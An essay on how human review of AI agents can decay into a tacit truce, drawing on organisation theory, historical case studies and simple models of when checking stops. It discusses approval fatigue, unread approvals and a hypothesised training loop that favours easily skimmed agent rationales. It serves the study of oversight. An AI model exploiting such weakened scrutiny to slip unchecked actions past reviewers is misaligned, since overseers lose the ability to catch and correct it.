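# Tacit truces in human oversight of AI and the slow erosion of scrutiny

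## Routines, truces and human oversight of AI: the basic ideas

Human oversight of AI is any arrangement in which a person can check, correct or stop what an AI system does. The reviewer is whoever does the checking. Organisation theory gives a reason to ask whether this checking stays strict. Some theorists describe a routine, a repeated pattern of work in which each person knows what the others expect, as a truce. People with different interests settle into a pattern that none of them challenges, but their conflict stays unresolved. In a truce over AI oversight, reviewers would keep approving what the system does while their scrutiny, the effort they put into finding faults, declined.

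Kai Zhou, a staff software engineer at the driverless-vehicle company Nuro, works with Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, running commands and changing files as it goes. Until August 2026, the default for most subscribers was that Claude Code waited for a person's approval before running a command or changing a file. Over a working day, this adds up to "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions for one developer, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time," Zhou says in Vorwerck's customer story, *Running auto mode in production* (2026). Nuro's engineers hated the prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous, for security and legal reasons, to let them skip the checks. Zhou had begun to build a small model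 that let about 90 percent of actions through and sent the sensitive ones to a person when Anthropic released its own automatic check. The story is a vendor's marketing, and it leaves open how closely the engineers read what they approved.

### Forms of human oversight

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system's behaviour. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Oversight takes several forms, and a reviewer can be strict in one and lax in another.

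Zhou's clicks answered approval prompts, which are an agent's requests for permission to take an action. The usual worry about these prompts is that people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for a whole task. Anthropic reads the gap as a sign of reflexive clicking, but concedes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, which would also produce a high approval rate.

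Code review comes after the agent has written something. A developer submits a pull request, a proposed change to a shared code base, and someone reads it before the team accepts it. Practitioners often treat this line-by-line reading as the main form of oversight, but the volume of code is growing faster than people can review it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) relays one developer's estimate that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 since coding agents arrived. In a survey of 203 developers reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up.

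In the same survey, how carefully developers reviewed an agent's code was a poor guide to how closely they checked its actions. An agent can delete data or read a password file without leaving any trace in the code it delivers, so careful code review does not cover its actions. Among the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the rest. The difference is not statistically significant in a sample of this size. Developers were reporting their own habits, and people seldom exaggerate their carelessness, but the sample was not representative.

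Outside software, the most common form of human oversight is sign-off, in which a person decides whether to accept the system's recommendation. For example, a technician accepts or declines an AI-generated maintenance request, and a radiologist confirms or overrules an AI reading of a head scan. Sometimes the law requires this arrangement. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interviewee from defence surveillance explained that national law requires a human to take responsibility for lethal decisions, whatever the technology could do alone.

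*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes how a hospital might sample AI-supported head scans after the fact. Staff would follow many cases over time, looking for drift in performance or systematic bias against one group of patients, neither of which a radiologist could see in a single scan. Sampling also lets an organisation check its reviewers by comparing their verdicts with a second review of the same cases. Sampling requires records, but only 20 percent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

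Some oversight takes place before a reviewer is asked to approve a command. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers set limits on the agent in advance, drew up plans with it and reviewed its output, but rarely watched it work. They aimed for what the researchers call "efficient, not perfect" oversight. A reviewer who approves a command quickly may therefore have put in the effort earlier, when agreeing the plan, which a count of quick approvals would miss.

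### Routine as truce

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter introduced the idea of routine as a truce in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), in a section titled "Routine as truce". Earlier in the book, they had treated routines as a firm's memory, because people remember how to do the work by doing it. That explains how people know what a routine requires, but not why they choose to do it.

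Nelson and Winter do not assume that members of an organisation are fully committed to its smooth running. Some workers will shirk when they can, and executives compete for power and perquisites. Routine behaviour therefore differs from obedience to the rules. In an office that officially works from nine to five, little may happen before 9:30 or after 4:45, and everyone plans around that. Deadlines slip by a familiar margin. Even rule-breaking can be part of the routine if colleagues expect it and allow for it. Someone who suddenly went back to the official standard could then disrupt the work. One can tell that people have reached an accommodation when they rarely surprise one another and nobody is forced out.

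Controls keep each side within limits. Shop clerks might ignore customers if the manager never looked in, so the manager's own routine includes looking in now and then, which keeps the neglect to a tolerable level. Each clerk in effect has an unwritten contract to do as much work as the usual supervision requires. More supervision would change the contract, but in routine operation no one supplies more. Controls of this kind deter gross abuse, such as a bank employee stealing from the till, but leave employees wide discretion. Within it, their behaviour depends instead on whether the employer can measure output, whether the task is agreeable and whether they expect a reward later.

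Nelson and Winter wrote about shops and banks, but the zone of discretion applies fairly directly to AI review. A manager can count approvals and rejections from a log but has much less evidence of how carefully the reviewer looked before clicking, so scrutiny falls almost entirely within the zone.

On their account, the contest stops because everyone would lose something by reopening it and would end up less sure of their position. Both sides come to value the quiet. They are content only in the sense that the people being supervised will keep performing to their usual standard, with the usual grumbling, and the supervisor will hand out the usual number of reprimands.

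The truce is rigid because no one has written its terms down. People infer them from precedent and read each other's actions as signals about whether the truce still holds. Someone may drop an idea that would benefit both them and the firm for fear that colleagues could take it as a provocation. Those colleagues are ready to rebuff even harmless moves in case one is a test of their resolve. As a result, changes that look easy and obvious from outside never happen. Nelson and Winter thought this fear of breaking the truce was generally a powerful source of inflexibility, though they allowed that organisations differ.

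They argued from illustrations rather than measurements, and later fieldwork has made routines look less rigid. *What Is Routine Dynamics?* (Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, 2021) traces a line of research, much of it based on close observation of people at work, which found that routines vary more than earlier theory had acknowledged and can themselves be a source of change. So the fact that a truce has held for a year doesn't prove that it would survive a modest challenge.

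The idea had a forerunner in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), where Richard Cyert and James March described a company as a coalition whose members never agree on how to rank their goals. The company gets by on what they called the quasi-resolution of conflict. Each department pursues its own goal, decisions have to be acceptable on every goal but need not be the best on any, and the firm attends to conflicting goals at different times, so they seldom collide. An approval prompt would suit such a firm. The security department can point to a person who approves every command, the engineers can keep up their pace, and nobody has to decide how much speed the company would give up for safety. Nelson and Winter add the reason people leave such an arrangement alone.

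Other scholars were slow to follow up. Lorenz, in *Organisational Routines In the Light of 'Old' Evolutionary Economics*, complained that Nelson and Winter had given the political side of routines "a scant five pages" and that research since then had focused on the cognitive side, on knowledge and memory. Writing before Mark Zbaracki and Mark Bergen published their field study of price-setting in 2010, he found it hard to name a single publication on conflict in routines that had made a real impact on the field. Similarly, much of the writing on AI oversight concerns what reviewers can notice and how tired they are, with less attention to what they stand to lose by objecting.

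### Four marks of a truce

An observer can use Nelson and Winter's account to recognise a truce by four signs: the parties have different interests, they have adjusted to each other, they leave the settlement unspoken, and whoever breaks it faces bad consequences.

The two sides' interests have to differ over the check itself. If a reviewer and a manager both want every fault found, however long it takes, they have no conflict to settle. Mutual adjustment means that each side's conduct depends on the other's, as the clerk's effort depends on how often the manager checks in. In AI review, a reviewer would probably check about as carefully as their own work is verified, and a manager would probably set deadlines that assume quick approval. If the deadlines changed, the reviewer's scrutiny would change too.

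In a truce, the official standard stays in force, such as reading every command before approving it, but people work to a different one that no one states. A company that announces a policy of examining one AI-written change in ten has also reduced its checking, but anyone can see the terms and argue with them.

The penalty for breaking a truce is its most telling sign, but also the hardest to observe, because it appears only when somebody breaks the truce. A reviewer who starts rejecting work that colleagues used to approve with little checking delays a release and implies that earlier approvals were careless. According to *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), many employees will dare to reject an AI result only if their organisation's practices protect or even promote such a decision. The paper treats this as obvious and does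 not measure it. The claim is plausible, and if it is right, the obstacle lies in the organisation and better training for reviewers would not remove it.

Nuro is a doubtful case by these standards. The interests clearly differed, but the engineers' dislike of the prompts was known, and Zhou began replacing them, with no drawbacks reported in the story. That looks more like an open disagreement being resolved than a tacit truce.

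### Habituation, justified trust and capture

Checking can decline for causes unrelated to a truce, and these causes require different remedies. A rising approval rate for AI-written code, for example, could result from any of these causes.

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated signal. It can happen to one person alone, without any conflict. Approval fatigue, as Anthropic describes it, is habituation. Lorenz draws on the institutional economist John R. Commons, who used "habit" for an individual's repeated behaviour and the psychology behind it, and "custom" for regularities that also rest on collective sanctions. A truce is a custom. If prompts become rarer or look different, a habituated reviewer should start reading them again, but a reviewer who approves because rejection causes trouble has no new reason to object.

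People who work alone are a useful contrast because they have no one to reach a truce with. In *Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026), a developer building a social app for live music, mostly with a coding agent, describes spending two weeks clicking through every feature the agent had declared finished to find the part that did not work. He calls the job a chore and himself a babysitter. He has kept checking, possibly because he keeps finding faults. If his checking slackened, habituation or trust would be the explanation to look at.

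Trust can be a good reason to check less. An energy-industry interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* described keeping people in control at first, then working out how to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system builds. That trust is justified if the system has become more reliable. The 12 regular AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) made similar calculations on a small scale, checking less when the stakes were low, when time was short and after a run of good results. One of them examined the system's work at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

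That reasoning goes wrong because a person who stops checking also stops collecting evidence about reliability, so their trust then rests on an old sample. Finding out whether that trust is still justified requires an independent measurement, such as a back-check, in which a second person inspects some of the cases the reviewer has already passed.

Trust may not fully explain why developers approve agents' actions without close review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70 percent of developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, against 43 percent of those who reported no such knowledge. If developers relaxed only where the risk was low, those who knew of such problems should have been more careful. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve actions faster, but the gap remained after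 the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review, for six of the seven types of action. These results suggest that scrutiny doesn't closely match risk, but they don't rule out habituation, time pressure or truce as explanations.

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. The conflict ends because one side has won, whereas in a truce each side keeps its own aim and would pursue it if that became easy. A reviewer in a truce still wants to find faults and would welcome a rule that protected rejections, which a captured reviewer would resist. Something close to capture can exist from the first day if the reviewer gains from approval, as when developers complete their own task by approving their agent's work. For this reason,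 Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating the roles so that whoever oversees a system does not benefit when its output passes.

### Who the parties are

A truce needs at least two parties who each stand to lose something to the other, and in AI oversight it is often unclear who they are. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes the person who oversees a system from the person who uses it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that with AI agents, one person often has to be both. The reviewer then has no obvious opponent.

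The reviewer's most likely partner in a truce is their manager, because the two match the supervisor and subordinate in Nelson and Winter's account. The manager wants finished work and a record that somebody approved it. The reviewer wants to get through the queue and avoid blame. Fast approval helps both, as long as the manager does not ask how the reviewer reached a verdict and the reviewer does not ask for more time.

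Colleagues are also parties to the truce, and they can increase scrutiny. Zhou runs the automatic check on all his own coding, but when the agent reviews a pull request for him, he goes back to approving each review himself before it goes to another team. One developer who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues read and approved every line, because people in meetings would make decisions that relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. A truce among people who expect careful reading would be as stable as one among people who don't.

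A similar arrangement exists between the company that develops the AI system and its customers. Approval prompts assign the checking to the customer, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who lack the means to do it. Both sides can accept this for a while, because the developer can point to a safeguard and the customer gets a fast tool. Anthropic disturbed the arrangement in August 2026 when it published the 97 percent figure and made an automated check the default for most subscribers. Responsibility still stayed with the customer. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," an engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck. The people who later rely on the approved work, such as a patient or a bank's depositors, have no part in any of these arrangements, although a missed fault may well harm them.

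Nelson and Winter's parties hold back because they foresee that a provocation would hurt them, but an AI system's behaviour can come to fit its reviewers without such foresight. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could produce this fit, though they do not claim to have observed it. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by signals such as user disapproval. A tired reviewer approves quickly and accepts a rationale that reads fluently. If the developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make quick approval easier still. This can happen without anyone intending it if the approval that developers measure differs from the well-scrutinised correct action they want. If the loop does occur, the result would resemble mutual adjustment,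 but the system would not have agreed to a truce or be trying to keep one, and only the people could end it.

Applying the theory of truces to AI review is an inference, because the surveys and interviews by Wu, Dissanayake, Dhanorkar and their colleagues record how people check agents, but none was designed to test whether reviewers hold back because another party would penalize them for objecting. A direct test would vary the consequences a reviewer faces for a rejection while keeping the prompts, the workload and the system's error rate the same.

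## Case studies of truces in organisations

Researchers have described truces most fully outside AI, in a manufacturer's price-setting, a gypsum plant in the 1940s and the trenches of the First World War. In all three, people left a conflict alone until something forced it into the open.

### Sales and marketing at a manufacturer

Mark Zbaracki and Mark Bergen wrote *When Truces Collapse* (2010) because they saw "scant evidence on how truces work". They found that a manufacturer's sales and marketing groups interpreted the market differently. The two interpretations coexisted during small price changes, but a major one brought the conflict into the open. *The Anatomy of a Price Cut* (Zbaracki, Levy and Bergen, 2007), a working paper, describes in detail what appears to be the same episode.

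The firm was an American maker of parts for maintaining machinery, with about 1,400 customers and more than 8,000 products in the division under study. Over two years, the researchers interviewed 27 people, sat in on pricing meetings and collected internal documents. The marketing group at headquarters set the published list prices once a year, and the sales force then negotiated discounts with individual customers, many of them distributors who resold the parts.

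Marketing studied aggregate data and cared about the end customer, who it believed noticed the list price. The sales force dealt with distributors one bid at a time, and one sales manager said the list price "doesn't mean anything to anybody" in the industry. Each group ignored most of what the other considered essential, but together they covered most of what an economist would want a firm to consider. The arrangement worked fairly well for small changes, because people who disagreed usually gave way and nobody had to settle whether the real customer was the distributor or the end user.

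Then the firm decided to cut prices on its newest product line, which it had previously bought from a competitor and resold under its own label. New factories had reduced the variable cost of these parts by 30 percent, and everyone agreed that the price was too high. A vice-president gave the job to a team drawn from both groups, hoping for consensus. Marketing wanted to cut list prices by nearly a third and advertise the cut heavily. The sales force wanted selective discounts. It argued that distributors would pocket a list price cut and that many bought too little of the line to care. One salesperson complained that a list price cut lowered prices on 80 percent of the business "for no reason at all". During one argument, a pricing analyst thought the two sides "were going to throw punches".

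The size of the cut had forced the groups to face questions that their routine let them avoid, such as who the customer was and which price mattered. Nobody had the data to answer them, and proposing to collect it could have started another dispute over how to analyse it. Each group also risked losing standing, because accepting the other side's reasoning meant conceding that its own expertise counted for less. Marketing had been treating the sales force as an expense the firm might do without, while sales people thought marketing knew little about the industry.

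The team recommended cutting the list price. The vice-president grudgingly agreed, and list prices fell by about 25 percent. Zbaracki and colleagues attribute the recommendation largely to the team having more marketing people than salespeople. Safavi and Omidvar (2015), in *Organizational routines during mergers*, instead summarise the 2010 article as saying that marketing prevailed by using the abstract language of economics, which salespeople found harder to use. We can't tell from one episode which explanation is right. Salespeople went on calling the decision a mistake, but their director said it was pointless to keep fighting. Authority had ended the fight without producing agreement, so the firm may have moved from one truce to another.

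During the two years of fieldwork, the researchers also saw the two ways of reasoning in ordinary pricing decisions, where they caused much less trouble. This partly answers the objection that any quarrel over a big decision can be described afterwards as the collapse of a truce. It is less clear that anyone had kept quiet out of fear of the consequences. Some of the earlier peace may have come from each group not knowing, or not caring, how the other reasoned.

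People in both groups did their own work carefully but did not question the other group's assumptions. A truce over AI review could look similar. A reviewer might approve a change to mean "I saw nothing obviously wrong", while a manager takes the approval to mean "someone has verified this". Both could be conscientious and never discover the difference. If the pricing case is a guide, a company that increases its AI-written code a little each month is less likely to argue about what approval means than one that doubles it overnight.

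### The no-smoking rule at a gypsum plant

From 1948 to 1951, the sociologist Alvin Gouldner led a study of a General Gypsum Company plant, which he published in 1954 as *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy*. According to *The Written and the Repressed in Gouldner's Industrial Sociology* (Burawoy, 1982), people at the plant recognised its no-smoking rule only when the safety inspector visited. Gouldner called this pattern "mock bureaucracy", which *Two types of bureaucracy* (Adler and Borys, 1996) defines as a pattern in which both parties ignore the rules. Gouldner contrasted it with the plant's safety rules, which managers and workers had agreed on together, and with its rule against absenteeism, which managers enforced through punishment.

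The smoking rule only partly fits the definition of a truce. Managers and workers had little to fight about, because neither side enforced the rule or seemed to want it enforced. The outside inspector had a different interest but saw only a show of compliance. AI oversight could work the same way where a regulator or a customer insists on human review and everyone inside the company considers it a nuisance. Protecting reviewers who reject the system's work would then change little, and an inspection announced in advance would find nothing wrong.

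The plant's wider regime was closer to a truce. Gouldner called it the "indulgency pattern", in which managers were lenient and paternal and workers responded with cooperation and loyalty. It lasted until the plant manager, known as Old Doug, died in 1948. His successor, Peel, introduced new rules and formal discipline, supervised people more closely, restricted moves between jobs and stopped injured workers from recuperating in the sample room. Chriss (2001), in *Alvin W. Gouldner and Industrial Sociology at Columbia University*, writes that rules backed by punishment became dominant at the plant and mock rules declined.

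The miners underground successfully resisted Peel's rule against absenteeism. Workers elsewhere lost their motivation to obey and held back effort, and after yet another change of manager they went on a wildcat strike, one their union had not authorised. The penalty for breaking a truce is visible here, although it took about two years to arrive and had other causes. Workers were also angry about broken promises, anxious about new machines and annoyed that foremen were doing workers' jobs.

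Gouldner made the change of manager central to his explanation. Burawoy doubts this with good reason, since the plant had changed managers six times in 24 years and only the last change threatened the lenient regime. Before Old Doug died, the company had begun installing $1.5 million worth of new machinery. Competition was growing after the war, and higher unemployment had weakened the workers' position. Burawoy thinks the crackdown could well have happened under Old Doug. If so, replacing the person in charge does not end a truce unless the pressures on that person change too. Gouldner's case can't settle this, because the manager, the machines and the market all changed around the same time.

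In a 1959 essay, which Chriss summarises, Gouldner also argued that repeated acts of conformity lose value, so later ones earn less goodwill than the first. His claim covers only conformity, but if it extends to truces, a manager's leniency or a reviewer's quick approval would soon stop counting as a favour. Withdrawing it could still cause anger, as Peel found, which would make a truce harder to leave than to enter.

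Other researchers have found mock bureaucracy in much more dangerous workplaces. In *Patterns of 'Mock Bureaucracy' in Mining Disasters*, Hynes and Prasad (1997) define it as open violation of safety rules at work and use the idea to analyse the explosion at the Westray coal mine. In *Carbon copy*, Reveley and Singleton (2018) apply it to colliery explosions in early twentieth-century Britain and to the 2010 Pike River explosion in New Zealand. They conclude that mock bureaucracies existed in British underground coal mining from the time the first safety rules appeared.

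These studies are evidence against the idea that people stay strict when lives are at stake. We cannot use them to estimate how often ignored rules lead to disaster, because the researchers started from explosions and worked backwards. They read official inquiries, and a mine where everybody ignored the rules and nothing exploded would not have had one.

### Live and let live in the trenches

On quiet parts of the Western Front, soldiers often avoided killing the enemy, against their commanders' wishes. The British sociologist Tony Ashworth reconstructed this "live and let live" system in a 1980 book, using diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all 57 British divisions and some French and German material. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used Ashworth's history in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) to test a theory of how cooperation starts and lasts.

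Axelrod treats two small units facing each other as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each can shoot to kill or deliberately shoot to miss. There are four payoffs:

- T, for shooting to kill while the enemy holds back;
- R, when both hold back;
- P, when both shoot to kill;
- S, for holding back alone.

He argues that a unit does best by attacking an enemy that holds back (T), followed by mutual restraint (R), mutual attack (P), and holding back while the enemy attacks (S), so T > R > P > S. In a single encounter, shooting to kill is then better whatever the enemy does, but if both sides do this, they get P, which is worse for both than R. He also assumes that R > (T + S)/2, so steady restraint beats taking turns at attacking. But the same battalions faced each other for long periods, so each could hold back for as long as the enemy did and retaliate otherwise. The prospect of retaliation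 could then outweigh what a unit would gain by attacking today.

An article on Good Authority, a political science site, argues that Axelrod misapplies game theory here, and notes that Joanne Gowa made the same point in a 1986 review. The assumption that T > R looks vulnerable. Axelrod justifies it by saying that a weaker enemy would improve a unit's chances in a later battle. But if firing mainly drew attention to whoever fired, holding back was safer and the soldiers had no dilemma. Still, the evidence that they held back and were in conflict with headquarters, which wanted constant aggression, does not depend on the model.

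Soldiers made some of the first truces openly, by shouting or signalling, and in one sector both sides reserved eight to nine in the morning for "private business". Commanders stopped this by court-martialling several soldiers and punishing whole battalions. Unspoken truces lasted longer, because headquarters could forbid agreements much more easily than it could stop soldiers from aiming badly. Each side left the other's ration wagons alone, knowing that the enemy could shell its wagons in return. Heavy rain stopped the fighting in places, and sometimes the quiet continued after the weather improved.

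The soldiers also maintained the threat of punishment. German snipers fired at a spot on a cottage wall until they cut a hole in it, which showed the British what they could do if they chose. When one side went too far, the other commonly hit back two or three times as hard.

The artillery threatened these truces because gunners sat further back and had less to fear from retaliation. The infantry therefore courted the artillery's forward observers, sometimes with gifts of food, and told new observers that they hoped there would be no trouble. Someone who can break a truce without suffering for it endangers everyone else in it. In a software team, that person might be a security engineer who does not share the release deadline, and colleagues might have good reason to be friendly to them.

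Rotation did not end the truces. About every eight days, a battalion changed places with another billeted behind it, and the departing soldiers explained the local understandings to the new arrivals. Sometimes they needed to say little more than "Mr. Bosche ain't a bad fellow". Any scheme that rotates inspectors runs a similar risk, because a newcomer who learns the job from the person leaving may learn the truce as part of it. The trenches favoured such handovers, though, since the enemy unit often stayed put and would quickly have taught a newcomer the same lesson by force.

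Headquarters could generally enforce any order it could monitor directly, but it could not tell from a distance who was shooting to kill. Soldiers exploited this with rituals. A German soldier described the British "evening gun", which fired at the same target at seven o'clock so reliably that some of his comrades crawled out to watch the shell burst. The shelling looked like aggression to senior officers, but the men opposite understood it as a sign of peace. When headquarters demanded evidence of patrols in no man's land, one unit kept a coil of German wire and sent headquarters a piece each time.

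The evening gun is probably the closest parallel to a reviewer who approves without looking. A count of approvals doesn't show whether anyone checked the work, just as a count of shells fired doesn't show whether anyone was trying to hit something. The soldiers meant to deceive, but reviewers can approve without looking even if they don't intend to deceive anyone. The coil of wire suggests that demands for more evidence can lead people to fake it more convincingly.

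According to Axelrod, hundreds of small raids ended the system by destroying the conditions that the truces depended on. Headquarters ordered parties of ten to two hundred men to kill or capture enemy soldiers in their trenches. A unit could not pretend to have carried out a raid, because a real one produced prisoners if it succeeded and casualties if it failed. After a raid, neither side knew what to expect. Headquarters also controlled the size of the retaliation, so soldiers could no longer let the fighting die down.

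The British command ordered the raids to show its French allies that it was doing its part, not to break truces. It also hoped to raise morale and inflict more casualties than it suffered, but whether it did either is still in dispute. The case therefore supports the claim that results people cannot fake can break a truce, even by accident, though it leaves open whether the army fought any better afterwards.

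Compulsory raiding had a further cost. Long restraint had made some soldiers care about the men opposite. After a salvo landed during one quiet spell, a German soldier from a Saxon unit climbed onto his parapet to apologise and blame the Prussian artillery. Once raiding became compulsory, soldiers felt obliged to avenge their dead, and each act of revenge provoked another. Reviewers and managers face much milder penalties than soldiers did, so a truce between them should be easier to break, but they too have to work together afterwards.

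### Changing a truce from above, by tool or by merger

A truce can collapse without anyone planning what will replace it. *Truce Breaking and Remaking* (Kaplan, 2015) uses the private archives of John Reed, who led Citibank through its financial crisis of 1990, to study a chief executive who had to break one truce and build another. On Kaplan's account, the existing truce had led to the crisis, and Reed's first attempts to respond failed. He eventually broke the truce and established new routines that helped the bank survive. The archives give a view that outsiders rarely get, but it is the chief executive's view, and people lower in the bank might have given him less credit.

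Kaplan distinguishes two parts of a truce. The cognitive part is a shared idea of what people should be doing, and the motivational part is a settlement over what gets rewarded or punished. The distinction is useful for AI oversight because a reviewer may believe that the job requires only a quick look and also know that a rejection will annoy the team. Training might correct only the belief, and a rule protecting rejections would address only the annoyance.

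New tools can unintentionally disturb a truce. Wiedemann, Wiegmann and Weber (2018), in *Artefacts and the dynamics of truces in organizational routines*, followed one routine for 33 months after an organisation introduced a new artefact, an object people use in their work, such as a document or piece of software. The artefact's content let people pursue their own interests, which made the routine run less smoothly. A dashboard of review times could have a similar effect on AI oversight. Reviewers might use it to argue for more time, while managers might use it to complain that reviewers are slow. The study gives no reason to assume that the side asking for more scrutiny would win.

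The same pressure can also have different effects on two routines in one organisation. Safavi and Omidvar studied the merger of Edinburgh College of Art with the much larger University of Edinburgh, which wanted to centralise the college's administration. They compared admissions with budget allocation. One became fully centralised, and attempts to centralise the other failed. They attribute the difference to the wider setting in which each routine operated and the standing of the people who carried it out. The comparison is stronger evidence than a single case because both routines faced the same change at the same time. It also suggests that a company could impose the same review policy on two teams and see a truce end in only one.

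Experiments on the subject are rare. In *Beyond the truce*, Oehler, Stumpf-Wollersheim and colleagues (2021) had teams solve recurring challenges in the computer game Minecraft. They independently varied whether a team experienced conflict over the task and whether it experienced conflict between its members, so teams had both kinds, one kind or neither. Each kind of conflict made teams more likely to attempt something new and less likely to settle into a routine.

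Because the researchers created the conflict themselves, they could show more cleanly than any case study that it caused the change. The result supports the idea that a routine needs some degree of peace. It does not show that people keep the peace because they fear the consequences of breaking it, since the experiment varied the conflict but not what happened to people who objected. Teams brought together for a game also have no careers to protect. A team of reviewers that abandoned its routine might just find a new way to get through the queue, rather than check more carefully.

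### How common truces are

Case studies are good for finding conflict that ordinary records miss. The manufacturer's price lists, for example, could not have shown that its sales and marketing groups disagreed about who the customer was. Case studies also establish the order of events, which let Burawoy point out that the new machinery at the gypsum plant came before the new manager.

The case studies give no estimate of how many organisations have truces. Researchers tend to notice a truce when it breaks or when it surprises an outsider, such as the British staff officer who saw German soldiers walking about within rifle range. People have little reason to write about a truce that holds. Ashworth came closest to broad coverage, with sources from nearly the whole British army in France and Belgium, but a few diaries and letters per division are not enough to estimate what share of the time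 its soldiers were holding back. The same gap exists for AI oversight. A convincing account of one team in which reviewers have stopped probing would prove that this can happen, but would be almost no evidence about other teams.

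## Models of when checking stops

Case studies can establish that people stopped probing, but a clean record, fear of trouble and tiredness can all lead to the same quick approval. Mathematical models separate these causes. Each starts from a few assumptions about what a reviewer knows, wants or can manage, from which one can work out when checking stops and which assumption made it stop. In one model, the reviewer learns only by checking. A second, the only one of the three that can produce a truce, is a game between an inspector and someone tempted to cut corners. In the third, the reviewer gets tired.

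### A reviewer who learns only by checking

Suppose a reviewer works alone through a stream of similar items, such as an agent's code changes. Let q be the chance that checking an item turns up a fault. The reviewer starts with a uniform prior, treating every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n checks that find no fault, the reviewer's estimate of q under Bayes' rule is 1/(n + 2). The estimate is 1/2 before any checks, 1/12 after ten clean checks and 1/102 after a hundred.

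Suppose, as an illustration, that a check takes 1 minute and finding a fault saves 100 minutes of later repairs. After n clean checks, checking the next item saves 100/(n + 2) minutes on average. When n reaches 98, this equals the 1 minute the check takes. A reviewer who weighs only the item at hand makes one more check, expecting to break even, and stops after 99.

Published models contain similar thresholds. In *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), trusting an AI's answer is better than checking it once the AI's error rate falls below the cost of a check divided by the damage from an error. If a check costs 1 and an error does 100 in damage, trusting is better once the AI is more than 99 percent reliable.

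The reviewer in this model stops checking on thin evidence, although nobody is lazy or afraid and the trust looks justified at the time. After 99 clean checks, by the reviewer's own reckoning, q still has a 37 percent chance of being above 1 percent, the level at which checking is worthwhile. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a worker should stop only when 95 percent confident that the error rate is below the break-even point. This takes 352 clean audits in Lijo's example, where a missed defect wastes ten hours. With the numbers used here, it takes 299, about three times as many as the reviewer made.

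A reviewer who thinks ahead would also keep checking for longer, because each check informs later decisions as well as the current one. But if the work ahead is finite, they too would stop after a long enough clean record.

If the agent then gets worse, perhaps because its developer released a new version, and q rises to 5 percent, each check would save 5 minutes on average for 1 minute's work. The reviewer cannot find this out, because checking was the only source of evidence. Their estimate stays at 1 in 101, and every fault goes through.

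A standing rule to check some items at random, whatever the record, fixes this. If 5 percent of items are faulty, checking 2 percent of all items finds the first fault after 1,000 items on average, since 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. Checking 10 percent finds it after 200. Both rates take 20 checks on average, or 20 minutes, to find the first fault, but 49 faults get through in the meantime at the lower rate and 9 at the higher. At 100 minutes a fault, repairs take 4,900 minutes at the lower rate and 900 at the higher.

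Lijo's model also estimates how much time a worker loses by misjudging the error rate. It treats checking as a search that takes 5 minutes on average to find a defect if there is one, and a worker who knows the true error rate searches for longer when errors are more common. A worker who believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but has a net loss of 33.5 minutes once the extra defects are counted. Believing that errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about 7 minutes. These figures hold only while errors are common enough for the worker to check at all, but they suggest that a reviewer who is unsure should err on the side of checking.

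To test the idea, Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs against company filings. When told that the drafting system's error rate was a tenth of its actual rate, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, instead of none. It also tended to check everything or nothing, switching close to the break-even point in its instructions, whereas the theory predicted a gradual change. Lijo notes that these results are not direct evidence about people.

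The stopping result depends on the assumption that only a check reveals a fault. If one in ten missed faults were later reported to the reviewer, the 5 percent fault rate would become apparent after about 200 items, as quickly as with a 10 percent random check. The reviewer may well hear about a crash in a live product, but may never hear that an agent copied a password somewhere it should not have. The model is most plausible for faults of the second kind.

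### The inspection game

The learning reviewer looks for faults that do not react to being checked, but a person who might cut corners decides whether to do so based on how often someone checks. In 1989, the political scientist George Tsebelis used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a rational opponent as part of nature. He and two critics returned to the argument in a joint article, *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990).

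Game theorists study this situation as an inspection game. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned some of the first serious work on such games in the early 1960s, to plan arms control inspections. The same model fits a manager supervising a reviewer. The reviewer can read an item properly or approve it unread, which is the violation. The manager can back-check the item or leave it. A reviewer who approves an item unread gains 2 in saved effort if the manager misses it and loses 8 if the manager catches it. The manager loses 1 by back-checking, but prevents a loss of 10 if the reviewer has not read the item.

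| | Reviewer reads the item | Reviewer approves it unread |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager back-checks** | Manager −1, reviewer 0 | Manager −1, reviewer −8 |
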